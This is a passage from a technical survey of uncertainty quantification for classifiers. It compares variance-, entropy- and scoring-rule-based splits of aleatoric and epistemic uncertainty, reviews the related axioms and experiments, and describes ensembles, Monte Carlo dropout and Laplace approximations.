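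The variance follows from the way a Dirichlet changes with data. Observing one label of class k adds 1 to that class's parameter, which was s·m_k. The probability that the next label is also k is then (s·m_k + 1)/(s + 1). The probability that two labels are both k is therefore m_k(s·m_k + 1)/(s + 1), and this equals the average of T_k². Subtracting m_k² leaves

Var(T_k) = m_k(1 − m_k)/(s + 1).

Summing over the classes gives

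EU = (1 − Σ m_k²)/(s + 1) and AU = s · EU.

*Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* (Duan, Caffo and colleagues, 2023) gives these formulas for single classes and for the sum over classes. The epistemic share of the total, EU/TU, is 1/(s + 1) regardless of the mean.

| Parameters | Precision | AU | EU | TU | EU/TU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.667 | 0.250 |
| (20, 20, 20) | 60 | 0.656 | 0.011 | 0.667 | 0.016 |
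| (18, 1, 1) | 20 | 0.176 | 0.009 | 0.185 | 0.048 |

The first two distributions have the same average prediction, one third for each class. With parameters (1, 1, 1), every combination of class probabilities is equally likely, so a quarter of the variance is epistemic. With (20, 20, 20), the class probabilities are almost certainly close to one third each, and nearly all the variance is noise.

The third row has a lower EU than the second, although its precision is only a third as high, because its mean is close to certainty and leaves little variance to divide. Ranking inputs by EU can therefore give a different order from ranking them by precision, since a network that strongly favours one class can have a small EU even when its precision is low. The value of s, or the share 1/(s + 1), shows how much evidence the network's output implies.

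The formula also makes the class-by-class view less informative, because EU_k/TU_k is 1/(s + 1) for every class. In the digit example, EU is 0.045 out of a total of 0.625, a share of 7.2%. A Dirichlet with the same mean and the same share would have an EU of 0.018 for class 4 and 0.0135 for each of 2 and 6, so class 4, on which all the models agree, would have the highest EU. A chart of EU by class from a single Dirichlet is a chart of TU on a smaller scale, so a builder can't use it to find which classes need more data.

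The same limit applies to pairs of classes. Duan and colleagues extend the law to covariances, which can show which classes the models trade against each other:

Cov(Y_j, Y_k) = −E[T_j T_k] + Cov(T_j, T_k).

In the digit example, the epistemic term Cov(T_j, T_k) is −0.0225 for 2 and 6, and zero for 4 paired with either, because the models differ only in how they split probability between 2 and 6. On clip-art pictures of 65 kinds of household and office objects, Duan and colleagues found the strongest negative correlations between computer and monitor (−0.364) and between bucket and trash can (−0.239), which are plausible confusions. These are correlations between the labels Y_j and Y_k, so they depend only on the averaged prediction and could be computed from an ordinary classifier's output. They don't show whether the network confuses a computer with a monitor because the pictures are ambiguous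 or because it has seen too few pictures of either.

*Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* (2025) uses the same class-by-class measures with a "flexible Dirichlet", a richer distribution whose extra parameters allow the epistemic share to vary between classes. Ensembles also allow it to vary.

### Rare classes and costly classes

Variance has a drawback for rare classes. The variance of T_k can never exceed m_k(1 − m_k), so for a class with an average probability of 0.01 it is at most about 0.01, however much the models disagree. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, argue that this suppresses the signal where it may matter most, since dangerous conditions are often rare. They propose dividing by the mean:

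C_k = Var(T_k)/(2m_k).

Suppose half the models give a disease a probability of 0 and the other half give it 0.02. The variance is 0.0001, the same as if half had given 0.49 and the other half 0.51. But C_k is 0.005 in the first case and 0.0001 in the second. The larger score seems right if the disease is serious, because a patient with a 2% risk may need a test that a patient with no risk does not. The factor 1/(2m_k) comes from approximating mutual information, the entropy-based measure of EU. The sum of the C_k is close to the mutual information when the models' outputs are not too skewed.

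Toure and Stephens tested the score on 7,948 photographs of the retina, which a Bayesian network sorted into four grades of diabetic eye disease, two of them serious enough to need treatment. The system deferred the most uncertain cases to a doctor, and they measured how many of the remaining serious cases it classified as safe, averaged over all possible numbers of deferrals. Ranking cases by the summed variance of the two serious grades gave a miss rate of 0.650. Ranking them by the summed C_k of those grades gave 0.327, and using only the larger C_k gave 0.285. Ranking them by mutual information gave 0.436.

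The variance of the serious grades did worse than the variance summed over all four grades, which gave 0.457. This is probably because the network misses serious cases when it gives them a low probability, which also makes their variance low. The system then keeps these cases and defers others that it would have classified correctly.

The criticism of plain variance therefore holds when the task is to avoid missing a rare class, but how well the proposed replacement works depends on how one obtains Q. With five separately trained networks, the larger C_k gave 0.390 against 0.447 for the summed variance, a much smaller advantage. With Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats predictions from one network while randomly switching off some of its units, the larger C_k gave 0.419, about the same as mutual information at 0.425.

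Sale and colleagues had already allowed for classes of unequal importance by giving each one a fixed weight w_k in the sums:

TU = Σ w_k TU_k, AU = Σ w_k AU_k, EU = Σ w_k EU_k.

The split remains exact, because the weights multiply both parts of each class's variance equally. But the weights change which prediction counts as the most uncertain. With equal weights, AU is greatest when every class has probability 1/K. With unequal weights, the maximum is where w_k(1 − 2θ_k) is the same for every class, θ_k being the probability of class k. At that point, no shift of probability from one class to another can raise the weighted sum. Solving for θ_k gives

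θ_k = ½ [1 − (K − 2)/(w_k Σ_j 1/w_j)].

For three classes with weights 1, 1 and 4, the maximum is at probabilities of about 0.28, 0.28 and 0.44. As the third weight grows, the maximum moves towards 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, where the third class is as likely as the other two combined.

With four or more classes, the formula can fail. For example, weights of 1, 10, 10 and 10 give the first class a probability of −0.27, because the proof requires the probabilities to add up to 1 but not to be positive. The true maximum gives the first class a probability of zero and each of the others one third. When the weights are very unequal, the score should therefore be highest on inputs for which the model has ruled out the low-weight classes.

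The weights also can't represent every difference in how serious errors are. Each weight applies to a class, not to a kind of error, so a missed tumour and a false alarm get the same weight. With only two classes, unequal weights just multiply the score by a constant, because both classes have the same variance. If one error is worse than the other in a yes/no task, the loss used to choose an action should reflect that. The 2024 paper uses unweighted sums.

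### Ordered classes

Some labels, such as disease grades and credit ratings, have an order but no exact distances between them. Treating each grade as a separate yes/no variable ignores the order. A prediction split evenly between grades 1 and 2 then has the same total uncertainty (TU) as one split evenly between grades 1 and 5, although the second leaves a doctor with a much harder choice.

The common alternative is to code the grades as the numbers 1 to K and apply the ordinary law of total variance. This assumes that the grades are equally spaced, so that going from 1 to 2 is as big a change as going from 4 to 5. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction*, Haas and Hüllermeier propose a different set of yes/no questions: whether the grade exceeds 1, whether it exceeds 2, and so on up to K − 1. They split the variance of each answer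 and add the results.

| Averaged prediction over five grades | TU, one class against the rest | TU, grades as numbers | TU, thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half on grade 1, half on grade 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| One fifth on each grade | 0.8 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Half on grade 1, half on grade 5 | 0.5 | 4 | 1 |

With the threshold measure, the epistemic part also depends on how far apart the predicted grades are. If one of two models assigns probability 1 to grade 2 and the other assigns it to grade 4, their predictions differ at two thresholds, and EU is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If the second model assigns probability 1 to grade 3 instead, the predictions differ at one threshold, and EU is 0.25. Treating the grades as unordered classes gives 0.5 in both cases.

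However, the proposal still counts every step between grades as equal. The threshold sum is half the average distance, in grades, between two labels drawn independently from the prediction. Unlike the variance of the coded numbers, it doesn't square the distance, so an even split between the extremes scores only slightly higher than a uniform prediction in the table, instead of twice as high. A builder who knows that one step matters more, such as the one at which treatment begins, could give that threshold a larger weight.

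Haas and Hüllermeier compared six measures on 23 tabular datasets with 3 to 10 ordered classes. Three were the measures in the table, and the other three were their counterparts based on entropy. For the coded-number variance, the counterpart was the ordinary entropy of the class probabilities. To obtain Q, they trained ten gradient-boosted models, each a sum of many small decision trees, on random parts of the data. They then rejected the most uncertain cases first and scored how quickly the errors fell, on a scale where 0 matches random rejection and 1 matches rejection with full knowledge of the errors. They measured error both as the share of wrong grades and as the average distance from the correct grade.

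In the pooled results for AU, EU and TU and both kinds of error, the threshold variance was significantly better than every other measure. The six measures did not differ significantly for TU alone, or for the share of wrong grades even in the pooled results. The advantage came from the distance of the errors, where all three measures that take distance into account beat the three that do not. Pooling counts each dataset several times, and the paper notes that rejecting by AU, EU or TU gives highly correlated results, so the significance is probably overstated.

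One dataset, with three classes and 1,473 rows, shows the trade-off. With rejection by TU, the unordered variance scored 0.359 on the share of wrong grades, the thresholds 0.303 and the coded numbers 0.253. On the distance of the errors, the ranking was reversed, with scores of 0.219, 0.289 and 0.295. The order of the grades can therefore be ignored unless a small error is much better than a large one. In that case, the coded numbers are a reasonable first choice despite their crude assumption, since they did surprisingly well in the tests. Haas and Hüllermeier recommend them for models that tend to make large errors, and the thresholds otherwise.

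They also advise against training the models on a loss that penalises distant errors more heavily. If a patient is equally likely to have any of the three grades of a disease, a loss equal to the distance from the correct grade is smallest on average when the model gives the middle grade a probability of 1. A model trained on this loss would therefore have an AU of zero for a patient whose grade is completely uncertain. The usual cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, is a proper scoring rule, which means it is smallest on average when the model outputs the true probabilities. It is therefore better to train with cross-entropy and use the order of the grades only when measuring the uncertainty.

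## Choosing between variance, entropy and other measures

Most work on classification measures uncertainty by entropy instead of variance. The entropy of a prediction with class probabilities p_k is −Σ p_k log₂ p_k, in bits. It is 0 when one class has probability 1, and 1 bit for an even split between two classes. Like variance, it splits exactly:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy + mutual information.

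The left side is TU, the average entropy is AU, and the mutual information is EU. On input A, where all four models output 0.5, TU and AU are both 1 bit and EU is 0. On input B, each model outputs 0.9 or 0.1, and either output has an entropy of 0.469 bits. AU is therefore 0.469 bits, TU is 1 bit, and EU is the difference, 0.531 bits.

Mutual information is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the models' predictions from their average. It is also the expected information that one label of the input would give about which model is correct. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) traces the split to work on choosing inputs to label, where the aim is to learn about the model. Using mutual information to measure doubt about a prediction serves a slightly different purpose.

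About 53% of B's uncertainty is epistemic when measured by entropy, compared with 64% when measured by variance. The models and their outputs are the same, so the difference comes entirely from the choice of measure.

### One construction for both splits

Both splits follow from one recipe, which Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, set out for any proper scoring rule. Let ℓ(p, y) be the loss from reporting the class probabilities p when the label turns out to be y. If the correct probabilities are θ, the expected loss is

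L(p, θ) = Σ_y θ_y ℓ(p, y).

Now suppose that θ is a draw from Q, and let m be the average prediction. Then

TU = E[L(m, θ)], AU = E[L(θ, θ)], EU = TU − AU.

TU is the expected loss of someone who knows only Q and reports the average. AU is the expected loss of someone who learns the correct probabilities before reporting. EU is the extra expected loss from not knowing them. It can't be negative, because reporting the correct probabilities minimizes expected loss under a proper scoring rule.

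Squared error, summed over the classes, gives the summed variances of the previous section. Log loss, −log₂ of the probability assigned to the actual label, gives entropy and mutual information. Zero-one loss, which is 1 if the most probable class is wrong and 0 otherwise, gives a third split.

| Loss, on input B | AU | EU | TU | EU/TU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss (bits) | 0.469 | 0.531 | 1 | 53% |
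| Squared error | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 64% |
| Zero-one loss | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 80% |

The EU of 0.4 under zero-one loss is the regret from the earlier abstention example.

A short calculation shows what these measures have in common. Write H(θ) for L(θ, θ), the expected loss that remains when one reports the truth. Because L(m, θ) is linear in θ, averaging it over Q gives L(m, m), which is H(m). Hence

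EU = H(m) − E[H(θ)].

For a proper scoring rule, H is concave, so H at the average θ is at least as large as the average of H(θ). Epistemic uncertainty (EU) is the difference between the two. With squared error, H(θ) is 1 − Σ θ_k², and the difference is the sum of the variances of the θ_k. With log loss, H is entropy, and the difference is the mutual information between the outcome and θ.

One can also write the gap as an average distance from m. Let G = −H, which is convex, and let D(θ, m) be the height of G at θ above the line (or plane) that touches G at m. This height is a Bregman divergence. The slope term in it averages to zero, because the predictions average to m, which leaves

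H(m) = E[H(θ)] + E[D(θ, m)].

This equation is a general form of the law of total variance. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, use it for ensembles. If the outcome is a number and the loss is the squared error of the predicted mean, H is the variance of the outcome and D is the squared distance between two means, so the equation becomes the ordinary law.

Their starting point is a quantity that also involves the true probabilities. Draw an outcome from one of the models, and record the loss that the true probabilities would incur on it. The average of this loss over the models, the expected subjective risk, equals

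bias + EU + AU,

where the bias is the divergence between the average prediction and the truth. TU is therefore the expected subjective risk without the bias. The missing term can be large. If all four models give the photograph of a plant a 0.99 probability of pneumonia, then under squared error for the label "yes" AU is about 0.01, EU is 0 and the bias is 0.98. A builder can compute AU and EU from the models alone, but not the bias, so no choice of loss will reveal this error in the split.

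Alamri and colleagues also show that whether the divergence term can be called "epistemic" depends on what the builder deploys. If the builder will deploy one model from the ensemble but does not yet know which, the term measures uncertainty about that choice. If the builder deploys the ensemble average as a single fixed predictor, the same amount becomes part of that predictor's entropy, and the total is unchanged.

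For numerical predictions, the ratio EU/TU has no meaning under log loss, although it does under squared error, because the entropy of a continuous distribution depends on the unit and can be negative. A normal forecast of a river level with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres has an entropy of −1.3 bits, but the same forecast in centimetres has an entropy of 5.4 bits. Mutual information is the same in both units, because the effect of the unit cancels when one entropy is subtracted from the other. A builder can therefore still use mutual information for numerical predictions, such as the two-peaked forecasts discussed earlier.

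### What the axioms require

One way to choose a measure is to list the properties that any good measure should have. Wimmer and colleagues propose six, one of which is that no measure be negative. The table lists the others and shows how well the variance and entropy splits meet them for class labels.

| Property | Variance | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| EU is zero when Q puts all its weight on one prediction | Yes | Yes |
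| EU and TU are greatest when Q is uniform | TU only | TU only |
| Spreading Q out around the same mean raises EU and TU | EU only | EU only |
| Shifting Q towards equal class probabilities raises AU and TU | Yes | TU only |
| Shifting Q without changing its spread leaves EU the same | Yes | No |

Wimmer and colleagues claim that mutual information violates the axiom on spreading Q out. In their 2023 paper on variance, Sale and colleagues (who include Wimmer) call this claim apparently incorrect and prove the opposite. Their proof uses the fact that the divergence from a fixed mean is convex, so extra spread around that mean can't lower the average divergence. The example in the original paper doesn't support the claim either, because going from an even mixture of 0.45 and 0.95 to a uniform Q moves the mean from 0.7 to 0.5 and raises mutual information from 0.24 to 0.28 bits.

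Wimmer and colleagues are right that the entropy of the average prediction does not respond to spread, but neither does its variance. In their 2024 paper, Sale and colleagues say that the variance measures satisfy the strict form of the axiom, in which uncertainty must rise rather than stay the same, but they prove a strict increase only for EU. Any TU that depends only on the average prediction stays the same, as it did for inputs A and B.

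That leaves two real differences between variance and entropy in the table. The difference over shifting towards equal probabilities rarely matters in practice, because average entropy falls only when Q is lopsided. For instance, if Q puts 80% of its weight on 0.36 and 20% on 0.96, adding 0.02 to both values raises the mean from 0.48 to 0.50 but lowers AU from 0.803 to 0.795 bits. The difference over location is much larger.

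### Moving the models without spreading them

Suppose two equally weighted models give "yes" probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 on one input, and 0.05 and 0.25 on another. The variance-based epistemic uncertainty is 0.1² = 0.01 for both inputs because the models differ by 0.2 each time, but mutual information is about twice as high for the second input.

| Models' outputs | EU, variance of "yes" | EU, mutual information (bits) | EU, zero-one loss |
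|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.029 | 0.1 |
| 0.05 and 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.061 | 0 |

The reason is the curvature of G. For a small spread, the average divergence is about half the variance times the curvature at the mean, m. The curvature is constant under squared error, but under log loss it is proportional to 1/[m(1 − m)], which grows without limit as m nears 0 or 1. The approximation gives 0.029 bits for the first pair and 0.057 for the second, close to the exact values.

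Sale and colleagues defend the variance-based behaviour because EU should measure how much the learner knows, and in both cases the learner has narrowed the probability down equally. They add that if EU has to change at all, it should fall as the predictions move away from 0.5. Wimmer and colleagues make the same complaint about mutual information, which rises from 0.04 to 0.08 bits when a uniform distribution from 0.3 to 0.7 is replaced by one from 0.45 to 0.85. However, the intuition that predictions near 0.5 are more uncertain seems to be about noise, which AU and TU already reflect in this example.

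The argument for mutual information is that the significance of a 0.2 gap between two models' probabilities depends on what those probabilities are. An increase from 0.05 to 0.25 multiplies a risk by five, while an increase from 0.4 to 0.6 multiplies it by only 1.5. Models that output 0.05 and 0.25 are also easier to tell apart with data. If the label is "yes", the weight of the model at 0.25 rises from 50% to 83%. With models at 0.4 and 0.6, a single label can raise the weight of either one only to 60%. This difference is largest for rare classes. In the earlier disease example, where half the models give a probability of 0 and half give 0.02, mutual information is 0.0101 bits, compared with 0.0003 bits for models at 0.49 and 0.51, which have the same variance.

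Zero-one loss ranks the two pairs of models in the opposite order to mutual information. Models that give "yes" probabilities of 0.05 and 0.25 both predict "no", so finding out which is correct would not change the answer. Models at 0.4 and 0.6 predict different answers, so finding out which is correct could change it.

Each of the three behaviours is correct for some purpose. Someone scored on the squared error of a probability loses equally from either disagreement. Someone who sets insurance premiums, and loses heavily if a supposedly rare event turns out to be five times as common, is better served by a measure that is sensitive near zero. Someone who only needs the more likely label can ignore the second disagreement. Alamri and colleagues argue similarly that uncertainty measures don't need their own axioms, because the choice of loss determines them. This seems right for the location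 axiom, which amounts to a preference for one kind of loss. But it doesn't settle which measure to use when the loss is unknown, as it usually is for a detector of unfamiliar inputs.

### When the learner knows nothing

The axiom that both measures fail concerns complete ignorance. Suppose a yes/no classifier has no training data, and Q is uniform, with every probability between 0 and 1 equally likely. One would expect almost all the uncertainty to be epistemic. The variance split gives

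AU = E[θ(1 − θ)] = 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, EU = Var(θ) = 1/12, TU = 1/4,

so it reports complete ignorance as two-thirds noise. Entropy does slightly worse, with 0.72 bits of AU out of 1. Zero-one loss gives 0.25 out of 0.5. In the variance and entropy splits, EU is greatest when half of Q's weight is on probability 0 and half on probability 1. A learner with that Q knows that the label is not noisy and lacks only the label itself.

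The figure of 1/6 is defensible as a statement about Q. If a factory produced coins with every bias equally common, someone who knew each coin's bias would still have an expected squared error of 1/6 in predicting its tosses. But people also use the uniform distribution to represent having no idea about the bias. Wimmer and colleagues point out that a learner in that position can conclude only that AU lies between 0 and 1 bit. The reported 0.72 is then not a bound, and no evidence supports it as an estimate.

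The choice of prior can give the epistemic share of the variance almost any value. The uniform Q is a Dirichlet distribution with parameters (1, 1). A Dirichlet with parameters (0.1, 0.1) has the same mean and also represents very little evidence, but most of its weight is near 0 and 1. By the formula in the previous section, its epistemic share is 1/(0.2 + 1), or 83%, compared with 33% for the uniform distribution. Neither calculation uses any data, so a builder should not read these shares as facts about the task.

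In their paper on distance-based measures, Sale and colleagues reject this axiom for EU. They require only TU to be greatest for a uniform Q, and they want EU to be greatest when Q divides its weight equally among predictions that each give probability 1 to a different class. This fits the scoring-rule construction better, since a learner with this Q has the most to gain from being told the correct prediction.

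The ignorance axiom also conflicts with the assumption that AU and EU add up to TU. Suppose TU and EU are both measured on a scale from 0 to 1, and both start at 1 before any data arrive. Then AU = TU − EU must be 0 at the start, even if the labels are very noisy. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that one must give up either additivity or one of the other assumptions. They suggest that with ideal measures, TU − EU would be at best a lower bound on the true noise, and that this bound would rise to the true value as the data increased.

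They then checked how the entropy measures behave in practice by training models on between 1% and 100% of two image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). They used two ways of obtaining Q on each dataset, and in three of the four cases AU started high and fell as the training set grew. An average over poorly trained models apparently includes a lot of seeming noise that disappears with more data. They tested only entropy, but variance has the same weakness because its AU is also an average over whatever models Q contains.

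Aleatoric uncertainty (AU) is a usable estimate of noise only when epistemic uncertainty (EU) is small. If EU is large, a high AU is not a good reason to stop collecting data.

### Distances and sets

One response to these problems is to keep Q and drop the requirement that the parts add up. Sale and colleagues (in the distance-based paper) measure each kind of uncertainty by how far Q must move to remove it. Removing EU means moving all of Q's weight to a single prediction. Removing AU means moving it to predictions that each give one class probability 1, and removing both means moving it to a single prediction of that kind. The size of a move is the amount of weight times the distance it travels, known as the Wasserstein distance. The distance between two predictions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities.

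The formulas simplify to

TU = 1 − max_k m_k, AU = 1 − E[max_k T_k], EU = ½ min_q E[Σ_k |T_k − q_k|],

where T_k is the probability of class k under a model drawn from Q, and q ranges over all possible predictions. TU and AU are the same as under zero-one loss, but EU is different. For a yes/no label it is the average distance of the models' probabilities from their median, so models at 0.4 and 0.6 and models at 0.05 and 0.25 both have an EU of 0.1. The location axiom holds, and the measure still registers a disagreement that leaves the most likely class unchanged.

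However, AU and EU no longer add up to TU. For models at 0.05 and 0.25, TU and AU are both 0.15, although EU is 0.1. One therefore can't say what share of the total is epistemic, and someone used to subtracting AU from TU to get EU would get zero. For the uniform Q, AU and EU are both 0.25 and TU is 0.5, so half of the total is still counted as aleatoric even under complete ignorance. EU can also miss some kinds of spread. If two of four models stay at 0.4 and the other two move from 0.6 to 0.55 and 0.65, the average distance from the median remains 0.1, while the variance rises from 0.01 to 0.01125.

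The distance-based AU and EU are also harder to compute than variance. With a Dirichlet distribution, variance needs one line of arithmetic, and the distance-based TU is just as easy. But AU has no convenient closed form and requires simulation, and EU requires solving a constrained optimisation problem for each input. The paper does not compare these measures with others experimentally, so it is unclear whether a builder would gain anything from the extra computation.

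Schweighofer and colleagues also propose a measure that compares the models with each other instead of with their average. Its EU is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between two models drawn from Q. Sale and colleagues object that this EU has no upper limit. On input B it is 1.27 bits, more than the entropy of a fair coin. It is infinite if one model gives a class probability 0 and another gives it a positive probability. Mutual information can't exceed log₂ M bits for M equally weighted models, because the average always contains at least 1/M of each model's probability.

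A more radical response is to drop Q and keep only a credal set. This set contains only 0.5 for a coin known to be fair, and every probability from 0 to 1 for a coin about which nothing is known. A learner who knows nothing can then report that the noise lies between 0 and 1 bit, instead of giving a misleading average of 0.72. Wimmer and colleagues mention this advantage when they ask whether classical probability is the right way to represent ignorance.

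The set, taken as the range of the outputs, ignores how many models gave each output. If 99 models output 0.5 and one outputs 0.95, the set runs from 0.5 to 0.95, the same as if 50 models had output each value. The variance is 0.002 in the first case and about 0.05 in the second. With the set, a single badly trained model can therefore make an input look highly uncertain, and adding models to the ensemble can widen the set but never narrow it.

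Learning from data is also more awkward with an unweighted set, because a hypothesis can be removed only if the data are impossible under it. After one "yes" and one "no", every probability strictly between 0 and 1 is still possible, and this remains true after a thousand of each. To narrow the set further, the builder has to add a rule, such as discarding hypotheses that make the data less than a tenth as likely as the best hypothesis does. The width of the set then depends on the chosen cut-off, much as the spread of Q depends on the prior.

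Credal sets don't remove the need to choose a measure either. They don't provide an average prediction, so the law of total variance can't be used to split the uncertainty into parts. For a yes/no label, epistemic uncertainty could be measured by the width of the range of probabilities or by the gap between the highest and lowest entropy in the set, but these can disagree. The ranges 0.4 to 0.6 and 0.05 to 0.25 both have a width of 0.2, but their entropy gaps are 0.029 and 0.525 bits. Wimmer and colleagues concede that splitting uncertainty is not necessarily simpler in these more general frameworks. Test results for systems trained to output credal sets don't isolate the effect of the measure, because the predictions change too.

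### Tests in which only the measure changes

To see how much the choice of measure matters, researchers have to apply several measures to the same models. Sale and colleagues (2023) trained ensembles of five networks, repeated the training five times, and compared how well variance and mutual information detected out-of-distribution inputs.

| Training data | OOD data | AUROC, variance | AUROC, mutual information |
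|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | MNIST (digits) | 0.882 | 0.895 |
| FashionMNIST | KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 0.959 | 0.969 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | SVHN (house numbers) | 0.761 | 0.760 |

The largest difference between the two measures is 0.013, smaller than the standard deviation of about 0.018 between runs. This comparison slightly understates the evidence for a real difference, because both measures use the same networks and a good or bad run should affect both. But the paper doesn't report run-by-run differences, and a user would hardly notice a difference of this size.

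The same experiment gives an AUROC of 0.999 for variance and 0.998 for mutual information when the OOD images come from CIFAR-10.2. These figures are hard to believe because CIFAR-10.2 is a later attempt to reproduce CIFAR-10, so its images should be much harder to separate from the training data than house numbers, for which the AUROC was 0.76. A difference in how the two sets of images were prepared could explain the high figures, but that is a guess. The 2024 version of the work repeats them without explanation, so they are best left out of any comparison.

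The 2024 version also tests a class-by-class form of entropy, which adds up the mutual information of each yes/no variable. It scores 0.894, 0.967 and 0.745 on the three pairs of datasets in the table, so the choice of measure again makes little difference. The curves for variance and entropy also nearly coincided when Sale and colleagues rejected the most uncertain inputs and measured accuracy on the rest.

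Hofman and colleagues (2025) asked whether the best loss depends on the task. They started with selective prediction, in which the model may decline to answer the most uncertain inputs. One plots the average loss on the remaining inputs against the share rejected, and a smaller area under this curve is better. Inputs rejected later count towards the average at more rejection levels, so they affect the area more. The expected area is therefore smallest when the model rejects inputs in order of expected loss, highest first. If Q is accurate, the expected loss of the average prediction is TU computed with that same loss.

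The right score for rejection is thus TU, computed with the same loss used to judge the remaining predictions. Hofman and colleagues observe that researchers often use rejection curves to judge AU and EU too, though those measures are not designed for rejection. In an experiment, a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) predicted the type of forest on a piece of land. In agreement with the theory, the matching loss gave the best curve each time, most clearly for zero-one loss.

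For yes/no labels, all three versions of TU rank inputs the same way, by how close the average probability is to 0.5. With more classes, the rankings can differ. For example, a prediction of (0.5, 0.5, 0) is more uncertain than one of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) under zero-one loss, with a TU of 0.5 against 0.4, but less uncertain under entropy (1 bit against 1.37) and squared error (0.5 against 0.56). Someone who cares about wrong answers should reject the first prediction, even though the second spreads its probability over more classes.

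OOD detection has no loss to match, because the task is not to predict a label. Hofman and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and computed three versions of EU, with Q from three methods: Monte Carlo dropout, an ensemble, and a Laplace approximation, which draws networks from a normal distribution around the weights of one trained network. The table gives the average AUROC over three runs.

| OOD data | Method | Log loss (mutual information) | Squared error (variance) | Zero-one loss |
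|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (other objects) | Dropout | 0.829 | 0.822 | 0.702 |
| | Ensemble | 0.860 | 0.852 | 0.762 |
| | Laplace | 0.845 | 0.836 | 0.808 |
| Places365 (scenes) | Dropout | 0.837 | 0.828 | 0.714 |
| | Ensemble | 0.856 | 0.846 | 0.758 |
| | Laplace | 0.863 | 0.850 | 0.825 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | Dropout | 0.835 | 0.830 | 0.701 |
| | Ensemble | 0.872 | 0.868 | 0.776 |
| | Laplace | 0.865 | 0.856 | 0.826 |

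Mutual information has the highest AUROC in every row, but its lead over variance is only 0.004 to 0.013. Zero-one loss trails mutual information by 0.037 to 0.134. One would expect this, because the zero-one measure is zero whenever all the models predict the same class as their average, so it can't rank those inputs against each other.

For ensembles on SVHN, mutual information gives an AUROC of 0.872 here but 0.760 in the earlier experiment by Sale and colleagues, although both used the same type of network trained on CIFAR-10. Whatever differed between the two set-ups changed the AUROC far more than the choice between variance and entropy did. Hofman and colleagues also warn that mutual information's lead may depend on the kind of OOD data.

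The third task was active learning, where EU determined which inputs to label. The zero-one version did best on all the datasets shown, which included handwritten digits and microscope images of blood cells and tissue. The paper's explanation is that a label is most useful where the models disagree about the answer. But the experiments also judged the final model by zero-one loss. A builder who needs accurate probabilities, and not just correct labels, has less reason to ignore a disagreement between 0.05 and 0.25. The experiments all used Monte Carlo dropout, with three runs each, so it is unclear whether the result holds for other ways of obtaining Q.

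### A rule of choice

A builder should first write down the loss that errors will cause in use, then compute total uncertainty (TU) with that loss to decide which predictions to withhold. If only the number of wrong labels matters, TU is one minus the highest average class probability, and computing it doesn't require separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

Mutual information is a good default for flagging unfamiliar inputs. Variance is a reasonable substitute if the builder also wants a simple class-by-class account of uncertainty or already uses variance for numerical outputs, though its AUROC was about 0.01 lower in these tests. Zero-one loss is a poor choice for flagging unfamiliar inputs. For choosing inputs to label, the zero-one version of EU is worth trying if the aim is accuracy, and mutual information if the aim is good probabilities.

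Distance-based measures make sense when EU must be independent of location and an additive split isn't needed. Credal sets make sense when there is no basis for weighting the models and the decision will rest on the worst case. With any additive split, EU should be reported next to AU, and AU should not be treated as noise in the data while EU is a large part of the total.

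## Getting a second-order distribution from several models

The splits so far take Q as given. The usual way to obtain Q is to collect several networks, or several variants of one network, and treat their predictions for an input as equally weighted samples. How a method produces the variants determines how much compute a prediction takes and what disagreement among the predictions means.

### How each method works

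A deep ensemble consists of M networks trained on the same data with the same loss, each starting from different random weights and seeing the data in a different order. Every network processes each new input, so the ensemble needs M times as much computation for training and prediction as a single network, and M times as much storage. Gillis and Trappenberg attribute the method's success to the shape of the training loss, which has many separate low regions. Networks with different starting weights end up in different regions, where they fit the training data about equally well but can disagree on other inputs.

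Monte Carlo dropout needs only one training run. During training, dropout switches off each unit with probability p at every step, to reduce the network's reliance on any one unit. Dropout normally stops after training, but here it stays on, and the builder runs each input through the network S times, with different units off each time. The S outputs are roughly draws from a posterior, but they all come from near one solution. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, the method therefore tends to understate epistemic uncertainty (EU) far from the training data.

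The size of the spread also depends directly on p. Suppose the output is a sum of contributions cᵢ from the units of the last layer, and dropout scales up the remaining units by 1/(1 − p) to keep the average unchanged. If dropout acts on this layer alone, the variance of the output is

p/(1 − p) · Σ cᵢ².

The factor in front is 0.25 when the dropout rate p is 0.2 and 1 when p is 0.5. Raising the rate from 0.2 to 0.5 after training would therefore quadruple the reported EU, even though the trained weights stay the same. The rate used in training also controls how strongly dropout regularizes the network, so a builder can't choose it based on the uncertainty alone.

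The Laplace approximation also starts from one trained network. It fits a normal distribution centred on the trained weights, with a covariance equal to the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The distribution is narrow in directions where the loss rises steeply and wide in directions where it is flat. One can draw S sets of weights from it and run the network with each, or treat the network as linear in its weights and compute the variance of the output directly. For ten million weights the full matrix would have 10¹⁴ entries, so practical versions simplify it or cover only the last layer.

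Suppose the restricted version is applied to a last layer with a single weight w and output wφ, where φ is the feature that the earlier layers compute from the input. If there are 99 training inputs, all with φ = 1, and the noise variance and the prior variance of w are both 1, the second derivative is 99 + 1 = 100. The variance of w is then 0.01, and the variance of the output is 0.01φ². An input with φ = 10 has an EU of 1, a hundred times that of a training input. But if the earlier layers also compute φ = 1 for a photograph of a plant, its EU is 0.01, the same as for a training input, because the method treats the features as known.

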